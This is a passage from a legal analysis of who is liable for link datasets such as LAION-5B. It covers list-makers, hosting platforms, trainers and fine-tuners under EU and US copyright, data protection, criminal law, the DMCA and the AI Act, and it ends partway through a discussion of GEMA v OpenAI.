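A copyright owner can limit a picture's audience only by using effective technical measures. VG Bild-Kunst, a German society that licenses visual art, wanted a digital library to protect its thumbnails against framing, which means showing a picture from another website inside one's own page. In *Where the copyright holder has adopted or imposed measures to restrict framing* (2021), the EU Court explains that framing needs permission if it gets round such protection. The Court requires technical measures because other people otherwise can't easily tell whether the owner objects.

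The ban on bots in the terms of Kneschke's agency would not have made a link to his photograph unlawful. The rule for links is stricter on owners than Szpunar's view of opt-outs from mining, because he would accept a ban written in ordinary language if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

A row in the dataset rarely gets anyone past an access restriction. If a picture is behind a login, its address returns an error or a login page. The exception is a website that puts its pages behind a login but leaves the picture files open to anyone who knows their addresses. If such an address also appears on an open page, LAION's software could have picked it up, and the row would lead past the login. Under *Svensson*, links that let people get round a restriction to subscribers need permission. The list-maker could reply that a login on the page alone is not an effective measure to protect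 the file.

### The American server test

American copyright law gives owners control over copying, distribution and public display, among other things. *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), decided by the federal appeals court for the western states, concerned Google's image search. Google stored thumbnails itself, but its pages made the user's browser load the full-size pictures from other websites. Many of those sites had copied the pictures from Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs, without permission. The court held that a company displays a picture only if it stores the file and sends it from its own server. Under this rule, known as the server test, giving a browser the picture's address isn't display. The court held that it isn't distribution either.

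Several federal judges in New York have rejected the test. A 2018 case concerned news sites that had embedded tweets containing a photograph of the football player Tom Brady, and a 2021 case concerned a broadcaster that had embedded a video of a starving polar bear. The judges reasoned that the Copyright Act defines display as showing a copy by any device or process, and that this definition doesn't depend on where the file is stored. They also thought the test made it too easy to use someone's picture without paying. The western appeals court reaffirmed its rule in 2023, in *Hunley v. Instagram*, saying it was bound by its precedent.

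A link dataset should be safe on either view, because critics of the server test object to pages on which visitors see the picture, and a table of addresses and captions shows no pictures. The dispute matters more for a search page like the one LAION used to run. If the page has the visitor's browser load the matching pictures from the source sites, its operator does not display them under the server test but could be displaying all of them under the New York rulings.

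### Liability for what trainers do

Even if the list infringes nothing, its maker might be liable for helping others to infringe. This requires that somebody does infringe, and American courts are still deciding whether people who train AI models do. Critics of list-makers can cite *Perfect 10*, in which the appeals court said that a search engine could be liable if it knew that specific infringing pictures were available through its system, could take simple measures to prevent further damage, and did nothing. For a list-maker, deleting a row before the next release would be a very simple measure.

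The U.S. Supreme Court has since narrowed this kind of liability. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), record companies sued Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers. Over two years, they had sent Cox 163,148 notices linking subscribers' connections to piracy. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

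On 25 March 2026 all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Cox. Seven of them joined an opinion that makes a service provider liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended the service to be used for that. The copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to prevent it isn't enough. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected the older standard, under which knowledge and a material contribution were sufficient.

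A list-maker easily passes the test of whether its product has substantial lawful uses. People use LAION-5B to study bias, check for abuse images and measure link rot. LAION does recommend a download program, but that isn't the same as encouraging infringement, and it advised people to use the dataset only for research. A company that advertised its list as a way to get stock photographs without paying would risk liability.

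Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the result. She would also have allowed liability for aiding and abetting, where a court can infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Under her view, a list-maker might be liable if it kept publishing a row after learning that the row led to a pirated copy and that a particular company was about to copy it illegally. Only two justices took this view, so a photographer who sends LAION the same letter has a possible claim in the EU and almost certainly none in the United States.

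American law can also hold a company vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The Supreme Court left this rule unchanged, but a publisher who gives away a list of links does not profit directly from infringement and cannot supervise the people who use the list.

### The safe harbours in Section 512

The US Congress created safe harbours for internet companies in 1998, in Section 512 of the Copyright Act. One protects services that store material at the direction of their users, as Hugging Face does when LAION uploads a list. Another protects services that refer users to infringing material through a directory, index, pointer or hypertext link. LAION's description of its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet" closely matches that wording.

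Under both rules, the service must not know of the infringing material or of facts that make it obvious, must act quickly once it does know, and must not profit directly from infringement that it can control. It must also have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. It doesn't have to search for infringements. To receive notices under the hosting rule, it has to register an agent with the Copyright Office.

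The drafters of the 1998 law were thinking of services that stay online and can remove a link for everyone, as a search engine can. A list-maker who deletes a row changes only later downloads, and neither safe harbour requires anyone to recall copies that users already have.

After *Cox*, someone who publishes a list of links hardly needs the Section 512 safe harbour. Justice Sotomayor argued that the majority had made the safe harbour for internet providers obsolete, because a company that isn't liable merely for knowing about infringement has no reason to meet the conditions for immunity. The same reasoning applies to people who publish links. The majority replied that Section 512 only creates defences and doesn't impose liability. Platforms that host pictures or copied text still have a reason to comply, because they might be directly liable for that material.

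### An index answers for its own links

Data protection law is stricter with list-makers than copyright law is. In *Google Spain* (2014), a Spanish man complained that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property over debts he had long since settled. The newspaper had published the notices lawfully and did not have to remove them. The EU Court of Justice held that Google was a "controller", meaning that it decided why and how personal data was used and was responsible for that use. On request, Google had to remove links from the results for a person's name if the information was no longer relevant, even though the page stayed online. The Court reasoned that a list of results intrudes on privacy separately from the original page, because it gives anyone a structured overview of a person.

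LAION decided what to collect and why, so it is a controller for the personal data in its link datasets. A person who finds their name and photograph there can therefore ask LAION to delete the row without first asking the website, even if the website was entitled to publish the picture. LAION accepts such requests, but it also advises people to contact the host, and that advice doesn't satisfy a deletion request.

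LAION's claim that a name in the caption isn't personal data unless the picture shows that person is also doubtful. Under the GDPR, any information relating to an identifiable person is personal data. A caption that gives someone's full name and criminal conviction relates to that person even if the picture shows only a courthouse. LAION partly concedes this, accepting that a name becomes personal data when it appears with other identifying details.

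LAION's search page for its table of 5.85 billion rows weakens an argument it could make, that a dataset is less harmful than a search engine because employers and neighbours don't use it to look people up. The GDPR also limits deletion where it would make research impossible or seriously impair it, but deleting a few rows out of billions would do neither.

The GDPR generally forbids anyone to use sensitive data, such as information about health, sex life or religion, without explicit consent or another special justification. In 2019 the EU Court ruled that this ban also applies to search engines that link to such data, but only within their own responsibilities, so they examine a link when the person concerned asks. The maker of a list of links could ask for the same treatment, arguing that nobody can check billions of links in advance.

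### Russmedia

The Court was stricter with a website that publishes users' advertisements. Its press release *Data protection* (2025) describes an advertisement that an unknown person posted in 2018 on a marketplace run by the company Russmedia. The advertisement offered sexual services in a Romanian woman's name and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

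On 2 December 2025 the Court held that Russmedia was a controller because the advertisement reached the public only through its marketplace. The operator of such a marketplace must identify advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is the case, it must refuse the advertisement unless another exception in the GDPR applies. It must also take technical measures to stop others from copying such advertisements to other websites. It can't rely on the EU's liability exemption for hosts to avoid these duties.

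Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. The law firm Reed Smith thinks platforms may shift from reacting to complaints towards prevention. A more cautious analysis on LexBlog stresses that the case involved a severe breach of privacy, sensitive data and an online marketplace. Woods (2025), a law professor at the University of Essex, notes that some people say the judgment reshapes the duties of online operators, while others question whether its points apply elsewhere.

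The argument that a platform becomes a controller by publishing what users upload fits Hugging Face less well than it fit Russmedia. The pictures that a list links to are already online, whereas the false advertisement in Russmedia's case was new to the internet. However, the list can be the only place that combines a name, a caption and an address in searchable form, and it may keep a caption after the website has deleted it.

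The duty to prevent copying is the hardest to reconcile with a public dataset, because a dataset is useful only if people copy it. Russmedia's visitors only needed to look at the advertisements. A platform subject to this duty would have to exclude sensitive rows, or at least give the list only to identified users who accept conditions, as LAION now does with Re-LAION-5B.

Checking captions in advance is also more practical than checking pictures. A program like the one Hong and colleagues ran on CommonPool's captions could search the text of LAION-5B for names next to medical terms without downloading any pictures. It would have missed the clinical photograph of the artist Lapine if the caption didn't name her, and it would flag many harmless rows, but a list-maker can't claim that no check was possible.

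### Links to abuse images

Criminal law usually requires knowledge, so list-makers have less to fear from it before a warning than after one. The details differ between countries.

In England and Wales, a person distributes an indecent photograph of a child by giving it to someone, or by exposing or offering it for others to acquire. A working link can be a way of offering it. The accused has a defence if they had not seen the picture and neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was an indecent photograph of a child. If the list-maker's own program scored an image as almost certainly sexual and the caption mentions a child's age, that might give cause for suspicion.

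German law punishes anyone who makes such material accessible to the public, and German courts have treated posting a link as a way of doing so. The offence requires intent, but it is enough that someone recognises a serious possibility of making the material accessible and accepts it. Filtering therefore matters legally, because a list-maker who tried to remove links to the material can argue that they did not accept that possibility. LAION had filtered its list, though not well.

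American federal law punishes people who knowingly distribute, advertise or possess child sexual abuse images. It is less clear when sharing a link to an image counts as distributing it. Platforms' legal immunity for other people's content doesn't extend to federal crimes.

No prosecutor appears to have brought charges over LAION-5B. Until Thiel's study came out in December 2023, most holders could say they didn't know the dataset contained links to abuse images. Someone who distributes the uncleaned version now could hardly say that, even if they couldn't identify any of those links.

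### What the platform must do with a complaint

The EU's main law for platforms is the Digital Services Act, which applies to services offered to people in the EU wherever the company is based. A host is not liable for illegal content that a user stores with it unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. The Act forbids member states from imposing a general duty to monitor, but hosts must give people an easy way to report illegal content, consider each report carefully, and tell the sender what they decided.

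The definition of illegal content covers any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity, so it can include a link. A dataset row that links to an abuse image would count wherever publishing the link is a crime. Linking to a photograph on an open website usually doesn't break copyright law, so a host may reject a complaint about such a row.

A report has to identify what it is about, and the American and European rules ask for slightly different things:

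| | United States, Section 512 | EU, Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Copyright infringement only | Any illegal content |
| Location | Enough detail to find the material or the link to it | The exact electronic location, such as a web address, and further details if needed |
| Reasons | Identification of the work infringed | A substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal |
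| Sender | Signature and contact details | Name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse |
| Declaration | Good faith, accuracy and, under penalty of perjury, authority to act for the owner | Good faith |

Someone reporting an entry in a list of links should give the file name, the row's identifier and the picture's address. The web address of the dataset's page isn't enough, because the page leads to billions of rows. Under the Digital Services Act, a report gives the host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A report that says only "My photograph is somewhere in LAION-5B" doesn't meet that standard, and few people can give more detail now that LAION's search page is offline.

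German courts have begun to examine the reporting forms. In *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (2026), the Bamberg appeal court held that a consumer association can sue a very large platform under the Act even though public authorities also supervise it. In *Meldebutton „Problem mit einem Produkt“ verstößt gegen DSA* (2026), the same court found that a reporting button labelled "problem with a product" broke the law. Nobody seems to have brought such a case against a dataset platform, where a form with no space for a row number would cause a similar problem.

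Hugging Face's own content policy bans illegal material, sexual content involving minors, and content that violates others' intellectual property or privacy. Anyone can report a dataset, and the company can ask the owner to change it, restrict access or take it down. The policy mainly concerns what users upload, so the company has to judge whether a row that links to a banned picture is itself banned. It also has no simple way to correct one row in somebody else's file. It can ask LAION to delete the row or block the dataset for everyone. Blocking the dataset would be disproportionate for a single photograph but reasonable for a list with a thousand links to abuse images.

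### Is a list-maker a neutral intermediary?

The best argument for treating list-makers as neutral is that a list adds no content to the internet. Every picture was online before LAION recorded its address, and a website owner can end access by deleting the file. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-392/19 / Judgment* records that the EU Court has repeatedly said links help the internet to work and support freedom of expression. List-makers can't know who owns each picture or what an address will return next year. If the law made them liable for every link, only companies with secret lists would remain. Open Future adds that Kneschke could not have known his picture was listed if LAION had kept its list secret.

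One argument for holding LAION liable is that it falls outside the EU's hosting exemption, which covers only services that store what others give them and stay neutral towards it. LAION chose the rows itself and rejected most of the candidates. It also copied the captions, which are content, not links. A link on a website normally sends the linked site's owner a reader, but the dataset's rows send a program that never opens the page, so the owner bears the cost of the download and gets no visitor.

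The case against LAION is stronger on neutrality. LAION selected 5.85 billion items by its own rule, so it is responsible for that rule and can be expected to check the pictures against lists of known abuse images while downloading them. That doesn't make it responsible for the copyright status of each picture, which it had no way to find out. *GS Media* already makes roughly this distinction for non-profit linkers, and *Google Spain* does so for personal data.

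Hugging Face has a much better claim to be neutral, since it neither chose the rows nor saw the pictures. But it helped pay for LAION-5B, and a host that sponsors a dataset will find it harder to argue that it only stored someone else's file.

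## The legal position of the trainer who downloads the images

Publishing links instead of images leaves the main act of copying to the trainer. The list-maker can argue that a table of addresses copies nobody's work, but a trainer who uses the table copies all the files it can get. Under American and European copyright law, the trainer needs permission or an exception for each stored picture. The trainer also has to check the files, because nobody else sees what the websites send on the day of the download. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed against the chipmaker Nvidia over lists of YouTube videos, describes the same division: "All copying, downloading, and circumvention is performed by the user."

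### Fair use and where the copies came from

American trainers mostly rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original.

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied the fair use test to language models in June 2025. One of them, William Alsup, held that Anthropic could train on books because the use was highly transformative, and that it could scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and kept them as a permanent collection. Alsup held that this was not fair use, and doubted that anyone could justify taking a book from a pirate site when they could have bought it. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of about 480,000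 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in favour of Meta, which had also used pirate libraries. Chhabria judged the downloads together with the training they were made for, so the source of the downloads mattered less. Meta won largely because the thirteen authors had offered too little evidence that its model hurt their sales. Chhabria added that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

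On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used case summaries from Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters, to build a legal search tool. The court held that this was not fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence. Ross lost even though it had bought its training material from a contractor whose staff drew on Westlaw, and the trial judge had also rejected its claim to be an innocent infringer.

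The pictures that a link dataset points to fit neither of Alsup's categories. The trainer didn't buy them, but the websites sent them to anyone who requested them. That looks more respectable than using a pirate library, at least where the photographer chose to put the picture online. Some links lead to unauthorised copies, though, and the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that knowingly using pirated data should weigh against fair use without settling the question. A trainer who doesn't remove known pirate sites from the list before downloading gives the photographer an easy argument against fair use.

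Photographers may also have better evidence of market harm than the authors who sued Meta. A company that needs a picture of a beach umbrella can generate one instead of licensing a stock photograph, whereas few readers would replace a particular novel with a generated one. Agencies also sell pictures for AI training. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm, but the trial judge in the Ross case counted the potential market for training data. No appeals court has settled the question for image generators.

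Judges continue to treat the way a company obtained its files as a separate issue. *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (Lee, 2026) let producers of adult films pursue claims that Meta had downloaded their films through BitTorrent for training. BitTorrent users normally send pieces of a file to other people while downloading it, so a company that uses BitTorrent risks a claim for distribution as well as copying. Downloading a picture from its listed address doesn't carry that added risk.

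### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in what became the best-known American case about LAION's lists. They later added Runway. They allege that the companies trained image generators on the artists' work, or built products on such generators, and that LAION's lists supplied the pictures. LAION is not a defendant.

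Andersen had found her work by searching for her name on Have I Been Trained, Spawning's search site for LAION's data. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick ruled that this was enough for her claim against Stability AI to proceed. A picture's presence in the list made it plausible that the company had downloaded it, though it didn't prove it. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims at that stage because they hadn't registered their works, which American authors must do before they can sue for infringement.

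Orrick also dismissed the first version of the claim against DeviantArt. The artists had alleged that LAION collected the pictures at Stability AI's direction, and they described nothing that DeviantArt had done to help. In August 2024, after the artists rewrote the complaint, Orrick let copyright claims against all four companies go ahead. The new version relied partly on the argument that the trained model contains copies.

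The alleged relationship between LAION and Stability AI matters for any trainer that defends itself by saying it used a public list. Stability AI helped pay for LAION-5B. If the artists could prove that the company also directed how the dataset was collected, a court would have little reason to treat it as an outsider that found the list online.

Orrick rejected the artists' claims under Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that also created the American safe harbours. Section 1202 forbids removing information such as an author's name from a work in order to enable or hide infringement. Photographers might hope to use it against trainers, because img2dataset saves each picture as a new JPEG without the credit embedded in the original. Their prospects have worsened since Orrick's ruling, because the appeals court for the western states, including California, rejected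 a broad reading of the section in September (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*).

### The suits over lists of YouTube videos

Video creators have sued under another part of the same Act, Section 1201, which forbids breaking certain digital locks. Ted Entertainment, which runs the YouTube channel h3h3 Productions, and two golf channels brought most of these suits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, Amazon seek dismissal of Ted Entertainment's DMCA anti-circumvention cases* (2026) lists six, against Apple, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI. Another is against Snap, which owns Snapchat.

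The Nvidia complaint concerns three link datasets. Each row identifies a YouTube video and the start and end of a clip within it.

| List | Source videos | Clips (about) | Clips per video | Licence on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowTo100M | 1,238,911 | 100 million | 81 | Labelled as commercial |
| HD-VILA-100M | 3,098,462 | 100 million | 32 | Non-commercial research |
| HD-VG-130M | 1,549,408 | 130 million | 84 | Academic use only |

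Microsoft published HD-VILA-100M and, according to the complaint, HD-VG-130M. HowTo100M comes from European research institutions and has a more generous licence. Ted Entertainment argues that this makes no difference, because the researchers don't own the videos and can license only their own table.

Because the lists are public, the creators could count their own work in them. The two Ted Entertainment channels have 431 videos in HD-VILA-100M. This count doesn't show which companies downloaded the videos. To show that Nvidia did, the creators rely on internal messages that 404 Media published in 2024. According to the complaint, one employee asked whether the company could use a research dataset for other purposes. Another, worried about downloading from YouTube, was told that this was an "executive decision" and that the team had "umbrella approval". By May 2024 the team had reported downloads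 from 38.5 million video addresses. The three lists together contain at most 5.9 million videos, so most of the material must have come from elsewhere.

Chmura (2026), in *Class Action Complaint*, alleges that Snap used HD-VILA-100M to build its own list, Panda-70M, which it then used as a guide for downloading. In that account, Snap was both the maker of a derived dataset and the trainer, and it started from a list whose licence excluded commercial use. The published sizes don't quite fit this account, because Panda-70M has 3.8 million source videos and HD-VILA-100M only 3.1 million.

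Suing over the breaking of a digital lock helps the creators because the claim doesn't require copyright registration, which most YouTube videos lack. It may also deprive ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, of its best defence, fair use. In its *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026), ByteDance calls fair use "critical in AI copyright litigation" and accuses the creators of presenting an infringement claim as something else to avoid that defence.

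The possible damages are enormous. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Ted Entertainment says that every clip requires a separate download, so that HD-VG-130M alone would involve 130 million acts and at least

130,000,000 × $200 = $26 billion

But a program can download a video once and then cut out all the clips. If each video counted once, the minimum would be 1,549,408 × $200, or about $310 million. These sums would also be lower if Nvidia downloaded only part of the list or if some people in it could not claim, and the proposed class includes only people in the United States.

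### Does YouTube have a lock on its videos?

Section 1201 prohibits bypassing measures that control access to a work, but not measures that only prevent copying. It does prohibit selling tools to bypass the second kind. The suits therefore depend on which kind of measure YouTube uses.

A YouTube video has two addresses, one for the page with the player and one for the video file. YouTube obscures the file's address with a formula that changes from time to time, known as a rolling cipher. The free program yt-dlp can still find the file and download it.

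The most detailed ruling is Saylor's (2026) *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, issued in Massachusetts in a suit by record companies against the music generator Suno. Suno disclosed in May 2025 that it got its recordings from YouTube with yt-dlp and a similar tool. It argued that YouTube's cipher can't control access, because anyone can play the music for free.

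Saylor compared the cipher with the encryption on DVDs. A viewer can legally watch a film on a licensed player, but courts have held that decrypting the disc with other software bypasses an access control. The disc would remain protected even if the studio gave away a player with every copy. By the same reasoning, YouTube can authorise access only through its player and still be entitled to protection against other ways of getting in.

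Two limits could still help Suno. First, a measure doesn't control access to a work that is readily available by another route. Saylor saw no such route in the complaint, since the player itself seems to go through the cipher. Second, using an authorised process without permission isn't circumvention. In an earlier case, a court held that a company hadn't circumvented a measure by entering somebody else's password. If yt-dlp simply uses a key that YouTube issues to every visitor, Suno may have a defence. Saylor left this question for a later stage, when the court will have evidence about how the tools work.

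ByteDance replied nine days later that the comparison with DVDs fails because encryption makes the film on a disc unwatchable, whereas the cipher hides only the address of a file that everyone can watch on YouTube. It compared the cipher to a lock on a cinema's projection booth, which keeps people from taking the reel home but doesn't control access to the film. This is a good argument, and if a court accepted it after hearing the evidence, the creators would lose the main part of their case. But it depends on whether YouTube's player has to solve the cipher before it can show anything. If it does, the cipher controls access to the film, even though the viewer never notices it.

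ByteDance also argued that only YouTube could sue over the circumvention of its protections, and that the creators had lost nothing through the circumvention itself. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the case in early October 2026. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, she found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of the protections.

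Other judges have reached similar results. Snap and Apple must both face the claims against them, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). A judge in New York refused to dismiss a suit against Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. These decisions took the creators' allegations as true, so they don't establish that anybody broke the law. A federal appeals court in New York has a case about Yout, a website for downloading from YouTube, that could decide the cipher's legal status. The judge in a suit against the music generator Udio let the record companies' claim go ahead but invited both sides to report the appeal ruling when it comes, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein denies Udio's motion to dismiss DMCA anti-circumvention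 claim* (2026).

Creators also have to connect a specific company to a specific list. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports that Amazon calls the claim against its video generator Nova Reel "entirely speculative" because the creators haven't tied the model to the datasets. Corley dismissed an ordinary copyright suit against Adobe in August 2026 for a similar gap. ByteDance describes that complaint as lacking facts to support the inference that Adobe had trained the model in question on the plaintiffs' works. A company that doesn't disclose its training data is therefore harder to sue than one that names the list it used.

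### Picture lists and digital locks

Most pictures in LAION-5B have no comparable protection. Their addresses in the dataset link directly to the image files, and the servers send those files to anyone who requests them, which in Saylor's terms means the front door is open.

The claim becomes more plausible if a website tries to block bots and the trainer's program gets through by posing as the Firefox browser, as img2dataset does by default. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a New York case about a tool that allegedly used false browser names, among other methods, to get past Google's anti-bot system. The judge let the claim go ahead against both SerpApi, which made the tool, and Perplexity, the AI company that used it. If other judges agree, a trainer could share responsibility for a disguise that someone else built into the download program. However, Techdirt's *dmca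 1201* reports that a California judge dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi in July 2026, with permission to refile.

Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) explains that a New York judge dismissed a publisher's claim that OpenAI had broken Section 1201, the US ban on bypassing digital locks, by ignoring a refusal in robots.txt. The same file may count as a valid opt-out in the EU, so a trainer who ignores it could lose its copyright exception there without breaking a digital lock under US law.

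### The AI Act's copyright policy

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs from text and data mining. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. Companies that offer free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from these two duties.

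The drafters wanted the copyright policy to apply wherever the training took place. Ordinary copyright claims don't apply that widely. Getty Images had to drop its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion from its London lawsuit because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

Small image models may escape the Act's duties. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its maker used more than 10²³ calculations to train it and it can generate language, pictures or video. According to its model card, the first public Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on processors that can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which gives an upper limit of

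150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

Processors rarely run at full speed during training, and at a third of full speed the total would be about 0.6 × 10²³ operations, below the threshold. A new company could therefore probably train a similar model on LAION's data today without having to publish anything under Article 53. Models that only compare pictures with text, such as CLIP, also fall outside the guideline because they don't generate anything.

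Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. An earlier draft committed them to make reasonable efforts to find out how other people had collected the datasets they used, but the final version of July 2025 does not. Signatories still commit to avoid pirate sites and respect technical barriers when they crawl the web, and to give rights holders a contact for complaints. A photographer can use that contact, but only if they already suspect the company of using their images.

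### What the training summary must contain

The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. It asks for the following about public datasets and websites:

| Source of data | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name of each, with a link |
| Other public datasets | A general description |
| Websites crawled or scraped by the company or on its behalf | The crawler's name and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of content and sites, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
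| The same, for small and medium-sized companies | The top 5 percent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer |

A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data used for one type of content, such as images. The company gives the total amount of data in broad ranges. It has to describe how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, so a trainer who used LAION-5B would have to explain what it did about abuse images.

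It isn't clear where a link dataset belongs in this template. LAION-5B is a public dataset, so a company could just name it. But the company also downloads the pictures itself from millions of websites, which resembles doing its own scraping. The answer makes a great difference to website owners. A company that used LAION-400M and had to list a tenth of its 5.6 million domains would name 560,000 of them, while a small company would have to list only 1,000.

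A photographer could not learn from either version whether a company had used a particular picture. If a summary names LAION-5B and the photographer finds the picture's address in the dataset, this does not prove that the company downloaded it. A list of domains is even less precise, because a picture on an agency's server appears under the agency's domain, and one on a content delivery network may appear under a domain the photographer does not recognize.

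Even so, a summary that names the list may be only a few pages long and still be very useful. It would supply the connection that the creators suing Amazon are accused of lacking. It could also help a photographer choose whom to ask for more information, and it would let child protection groups see which companies had used an uncleaned dataset.

Early summaries for the language models SmolLM3, from Hugging Face, and Apertus, from a Swiss group, show that naming public datasets is feasible. Those datasets contain stored text, so the summaries don't show how a company would report files it downloaded from a list of links.

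Companies have had to publish summaries for new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, they have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave out information they can't reconstruct if they say so and explain why. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can punish a company for a missing or misleading summary. But the Act's preamble says the Commission's AI Office should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance. The fines don't go to photographers, who would still have to sue for damages.

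### "We only used a public dataset"

Under American copyright law, a person who copies a protected work without permission or an exception infringes, even if somebody else chose the work. Innocence mainly affects the amount owed, since a court can reduce statutory damages to as little as $200 per work if the copier had no reason to suspect infringement. That is hard to claim for LAION-5B, because LAION's announcement said that the pictures remain under copyright.

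Public availability hasn't ended a case about copied books either. Authors accuse Nvidia of training on The Pile, a public collection of text that included pirated books, and of giving customers scripts to download it. Most of their claims have survived Nvidia's attempt to have them dismissed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). Somebody else had already copied the books into The Pile. A trainer who uses a link dataset has a weaker excuse, because they download the files directly from the source sites.

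The trainer can't shift liability to the list-maker. LAION's CC-BY licence offers the list as is, with no promise that using it won't infringe anyone's rights. If a list has a research-only licence, citing that licence may even hurt a company, since the creators suing Nvidia and Snap treat such terms as evidence that the companies knew they lacked permission.

The defence doesn't help much in EU copyright law either. A commercial trainer can't rely on LAION's research exception, and the general text and data mining exception depends on lawful access and on the opt-outs in force when the trainer downloads the files, however long the list has been public.

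The defence is strongest under the AI Act's summary rule, because a company that names a large public dataset has disclosed most of the information the template requires about it. Naming the dataset doesn't satisfy the separate duty to have a copyright policy.

Data protection law gives the trainer less room. A company that stores photographs of identifiable people for training decides how to use them, so it is a controller under the GDPR, as LAION is. It needs its own legal basis and must answer requests for deletion. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined the face-search company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, although it had collected its pictures from the open web. Those decisions concerned a product that identifies people, which is far more intrusive than an image generator, but they greatly weaken the argument that public pictures are free for any use.

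American privacy law is patchier. Two Illinois residents sued Microsoft under their state's biometric privacy law after the company obtained Diversity in Faces, an IBM dataset built from photographs on Flickr. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether using another company's dataset was an excuse.

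The defence of ignorance was strongest in criminal law before Thiel's study came out, because the American offence of possessing child sexual abuse images requires knowledge. The law also protects someone who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but a full download of LAION-5B probably contained far more. Trainers who can't compare their old files with Re-LAION-5B would be safest deleting the whole collection.

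## Fine-tuners and the people who pass on model weights

Someone who downloads Stable Diffusion receives a file of numbers, called weights, and none of the pictures that LAION links to. A photographer can object to that download under copyright law only if the weights count as a copy of the photograph. If they do, everyone who stores the weights, uploads them to a platform or fine-tunes them makes another copy. Otherwise, only the trainer is liable for the original training, and a fine-tuner is liable only for the pictures they add and for what the new model produces. Courts in London and Munich ruled on this question a week apart in November 2025 and seem, at first sight, to have reached opposite answers.

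### Song lyrics in the weights of GPT-4

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had supplied the lyrics in reply to very simple requests, such as a question about a named song's refrain, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. OpenAI agreed that it had trained on the lyrics but denied that this left copies in its models.

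The Munich court compared the model's answers with the original lyrics and found the matching texts too long and complex to be a coincidence, so it concluded that the lyrics were in the model. Under German law, a copy must be physically fixed, and people must be able to perceive it at least indirectly. Memorised lyrics meet both conditions, according to the headnotes in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the official text of the judgment. GEMA didn't have to show which numbers in the model held which song. In the translation by Taylor Wessing (2025), the court wrote that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail".

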